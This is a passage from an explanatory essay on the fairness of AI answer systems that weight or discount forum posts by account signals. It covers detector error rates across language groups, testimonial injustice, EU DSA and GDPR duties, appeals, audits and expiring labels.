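Suppose a campaign targets speakers of one language, so 20 percent of the accounts writing in it are manipulators, compared with 5 percent in another language. A detector catches 90 percent of manipulators in both languages, and 80 percent of its flags are right in both. It must then wrongly flag 5.6 percent of honest accounts in the targeted language and 1.2 percent in the other. Honest speakers of the targeted language are almost five times as likely to be flagged because more manipulators write in their language.

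If the detector instead had a false positive rate of 1.2 percent in both languages and still caught 90 percent of manipulators, 95 percent of its flags would be correct in the targeted language and 80 percent in the other. A flag would then justify a larger discount in the targeted language.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a system can have calibrated scores and also make yes/no decisions with equal error rates across groups, if its designers enforce the two standards separately. An AI developer could use calibrated scores to set source weights and a separate rule to decide which accounts to exclude. This solution is only partial. As the formula implies, an exclusion would still be more reliable evidence of manipulation in one group than in the other.

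*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness. For source weights, calibration seems more important, because a system that misjudges how reliable a group is will give worse answers. But even with calibrated scores, most of the people wrongly discounted can be honest members of one group, so a developer should also report each group's error rates.

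### When some people can't afford to adapt

People can change their accounts to satisfy a rule, but this is easier for some than for others. Suppose a system scores accounts on participation, and accounts with at least 50 points deserve trust. One group has the time or money to add up to 20 points, while the other can add only 5.

| Points needed to pass | Undeserving accounts that pass | Deserving accounts that fail |
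|---|---|---|
| 55 | First group, 35 to 49 points | None |
| 60 | First group, 40 to 49 points | Second group, 50 to 54 points |
| 70 | None | Second group, 50 to 64 points |

No threshold classifies everyone correctly. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) find in a more general model that the rule-maker's best choice wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some members of the disadvantaged group.

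Helping the disadvantaged group adapt can reduce these errors, but Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy sometimes leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the rule-maker. This can happen because the rule-maker changes the rule in response. If everyone can add more points, for example, the rule-maker can require more points, and people have to work harder for the same result. A subsidy also wouldn't help a whistleblower whom a long public history would endanger.

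### Can an accurate discount be unjust?

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes the wrong people suffer when a listener's prejudice makes them seem less credible than they are. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence shows that Tom Robinson, a black man accused of rape, is innocent, but prejudice keeps the white jury from believing him. The jurors reach a false conclusion and also wrong Robinson in his capacity as someone who knows what happened.

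Fricker doesn't consider every undeserved loss of credibility an injustice. She imagines a philosopher who looks up a stranger, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives his opinion on ethics less weight. The stranger is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker considers this an innocent error. Even if the philosopher had searched carelessly, she would call it a stupid mistake but not a testimonial injustice, because no prejudice was involved.

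Fricker's view that listeners should match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth supports a simple defense of account signals. If new accounts on a forum do make errors slightly more often, a slight discount matches the evidence and wrongs nobody, and a mistaken flag would be bad luck.

Some philosophers deny that accuracy is enough to make discounting a speaker fair. Roush argues in *Epistemic Justice and the Principle of Total Evidence* that whether a listener wrongs a speaker depends on whether they judge the speaker by reliability or by identity. On this view, a listener can wrong someone even by using a true statistic about their group. Posting rate seems safer to use than nationality because it isn't an identity. But an account's age may reveal little except that its owner has recently moved, which makes the difference between behavior and identity less clear.

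*Accurate Stereotypes and Testimonial Injustice* (Smith, 2025) discusses generalizations that are true but don't apply to the case at hand. In a society where fewer women than men have scientific training, women are less likely to have scientific expertise. But someone who uses this generalization to doubt a woman who works as a scientist is ignoring better evidence about her. Similarly, new accounts on a platform might often post spam, but that is little reason to doubt new accounts on a support forum where most honest people register to ask their first question.

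Crawford argues that discounting what someone says out of prejudice is wrong because the listener can't justify the discount to the speaker. This suggests a test for account signals, even where prejudice isn't the cause. A discount on a nine-day-old account would pass if the developer could show the owner evidence that justifies the size of the discount.

A developer can therefore defend the discount on grounds of accuracy only if they have measured how accurate different accounts are, because otherwise nobody knows whether the discount matches the evidence. If the developer learns that most of the errors fall on one group but keeps the rule, it is hard to go on calling those errors innocent.

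### Manipulation also silences people

Ignoring account signals can harm honest people too. Thieltges and colleagues describe how bots attacked #YaMeCanse, a hashtag that Mexican protesters used to organize against violence and corruption. The bots threatened activists and drowned out the real conversation with spam and messages against the protest.

Using signals can be worthwhile even when some flags are wrong. On the hobby forum from earlier, suppose each of the 950 humans posts one comment and each of the 50 bots posts 20 manipulative ones. If an AI system excludes every account that Katyal's detector flags, it removes 44 bots and 32 people, and the share of comments by humans rises from 49 to 88 percent.

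The other 918 people gain influence, but the 32 lose all of theirs. If those 32 include most of the forum's recent immigrants, the system may lose information that only they could provide. Counting a coordinated group once, without excluding anyone, would limit the bots' advantage with less harm to honest people.

Removing account signals wouldn't make judgments neutral either. As noted earlier, models already favor accounts with more followers, and people have their own prejudices about newcomers. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) studied the effect of giving Wikipedia's moderators an algorithm that flags suspicious activity. The flags appear to have made moderators treat unregistered and registered editors more equally. For editors who had no user page, the evidence was weaker, and some of it suggested the opposite. A good signal can therefore reduce unfair suspicion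 of unfamiliar people, but it won't necessarily do so.

### What is new about AI answers?

People know something is wrong when a platform locks them out of their accounts. But when an AI system discounts someone's posts, the posts stay online and look the same as before. The author can't conclude much from a lack of citations, because ChatGPT doesn't cite most of the pages it retrieves. The AI system's users can't see the discount either, so nobody is likely to complain.

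If one reader wrongly distrusts a post, the next may believe it, but a mistaken flag can affect every answer that might have used the post. Asking a different assistant won't help if the companies that run the two assistants use the same labeler.

The author usually has no relationship with the AI company. A platform can message its users, but the AI company may know only a username on someone else's website. These problems follow from how AI search works, but the harm they cause in practice has not yet been measured.

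### What does European law require?

The EU's Digital Services Act is beginning to apply more strictly to AI search. On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit as a very large online platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Both have until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

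*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm news sites. Researchers could also use it to study whether an account rule removes one group's posts more often than another's.

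It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the EU's search engine designation covers. Stan (2026) reports in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers finding information but largely excludes conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the narrower reading is right, the designation would cover excluding a flagged post from search results, but it might not cover a model discounting a post because of a note in its prompt.

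The duties to assess risks don't give an individual author a right to an explanation. When a service like Reddit removes or demotes a user's post for breaking its rules, the DSA does require it to explain the decision to the user and let them complain. This doesn't seem to help someone whose post remains on Reddit while ChatGPT gives it less weight.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may give individuals more recourse. It covers information about identifiable people, who can include the owner of a pseudonymous account. If a company stores a reliability score for such a person, they can generally ask to see it, have inaccurate data corrected and, in some cases, object to its use. But they would first need to suspect that the score exists, and if the system calculates a score for one answer and then deletes it, there is little left to see.

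The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions probably offer less help, because they apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Giving less weight to someone's opinion of a vacuum cleaner is unlikely to qualify. (The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so anyone relying on these rights should check the current text.)

### Would notice and appeals help?

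An AI company could let people log in with their forum account to see which signals affect it, or ask the platform to pass on a message. But manipulators would get the same notices, which could help them evade the rules. Thieltges and colleagues add that using more features may make a detector more accurate but harder to explain. Ng and colleagues suggest explaining decisions through examples and overall results without revealing how important each feature is. A notice might therefore give only a general reason, such as a short account history.

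People mistaken for bots may have no effective way to appeal. In May 2024, Ng and colleagues searched Reddit's forums about Instagram, Facebook and Twitter for the phrase "I'm a bot" and read the top 60 threads. In 41 of them, people said that a platform had mistaken them for a bot. Thirty described the consequences, and 17 of those had lost access to their accounts or had trouble logging in. Nine mentioned appeals, and none had appealed successfully. Five said they couldn't appeal, and four had received no response.

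These posts don't show how often appeals fail, because people who quickly get their accounts back have less reason to ask strangers for help. The researchers also couldn't confirm that every post was true. But the posts do show what a bad process is like. One person had waited seven months for an answer. If an AI system discounts accounts for their first 90 days, an appeal that takes seven months comes too late to help a newcomer.

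Appeals can also fail people when they require proof of identity. One user complained that Facebook wanted phone numbers and a photo. Displaced people may not have the right documents, and whistleblowers may be afraid to provide them. For an AI system, it would often be safer to let people appeal about a particular post by pointing to evidence for its claim, since checking that evidence doesn't require knowing who they are.

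### Would audits and expiry help?

Audits can find mistakes that nobody has reported. Ng and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each group and comparing profiles that differ only in one characteristic, such as language. An AI developer could also show the system the same claim from otherwise matching accounts in two languages and check whether the answer changes.

A small audit can miss a serious difference in how often a detector wrongly flags honest people from different groups. Suppose it flags 3.4 percent of honest people in one group and 6.8 percent in another. An audit would need about 650 honest accounts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and people would have to check those accounts by hand. The developer would also need to know which group each account belongs to. Language and forum are usually visible, but asking people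 whether they are refugees could put them at risk.

Katyal recommends treating a detector's results as input to human review, not as grounds for automatic action. People can't review every post an AI system retrieves before it answers, but they could review the accounts it discounts most often and any rule an audit finds unfair.

Expiring labels help people who never learn that they have been flagged. Suppose a labeler wrongly flags a random 1 percent of honest accounts each week. If labels last one week, about 1 percent of honest accounts have a wrong label at any time. If labels never expire and nobody withdraws them, 41 percent will have one after a year. Expiry also lets manipulators start again, but a labeler can label them again if they repeat the behavior.

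Letting a label expire works best when the cause is temporary, like a burst of posts during a flood. It does little for someone whose ordinary habits look suspicious. A shop owner who schedules a post for nine o'clock every morning will get the same label again next week, unless the labeler changes the rule.
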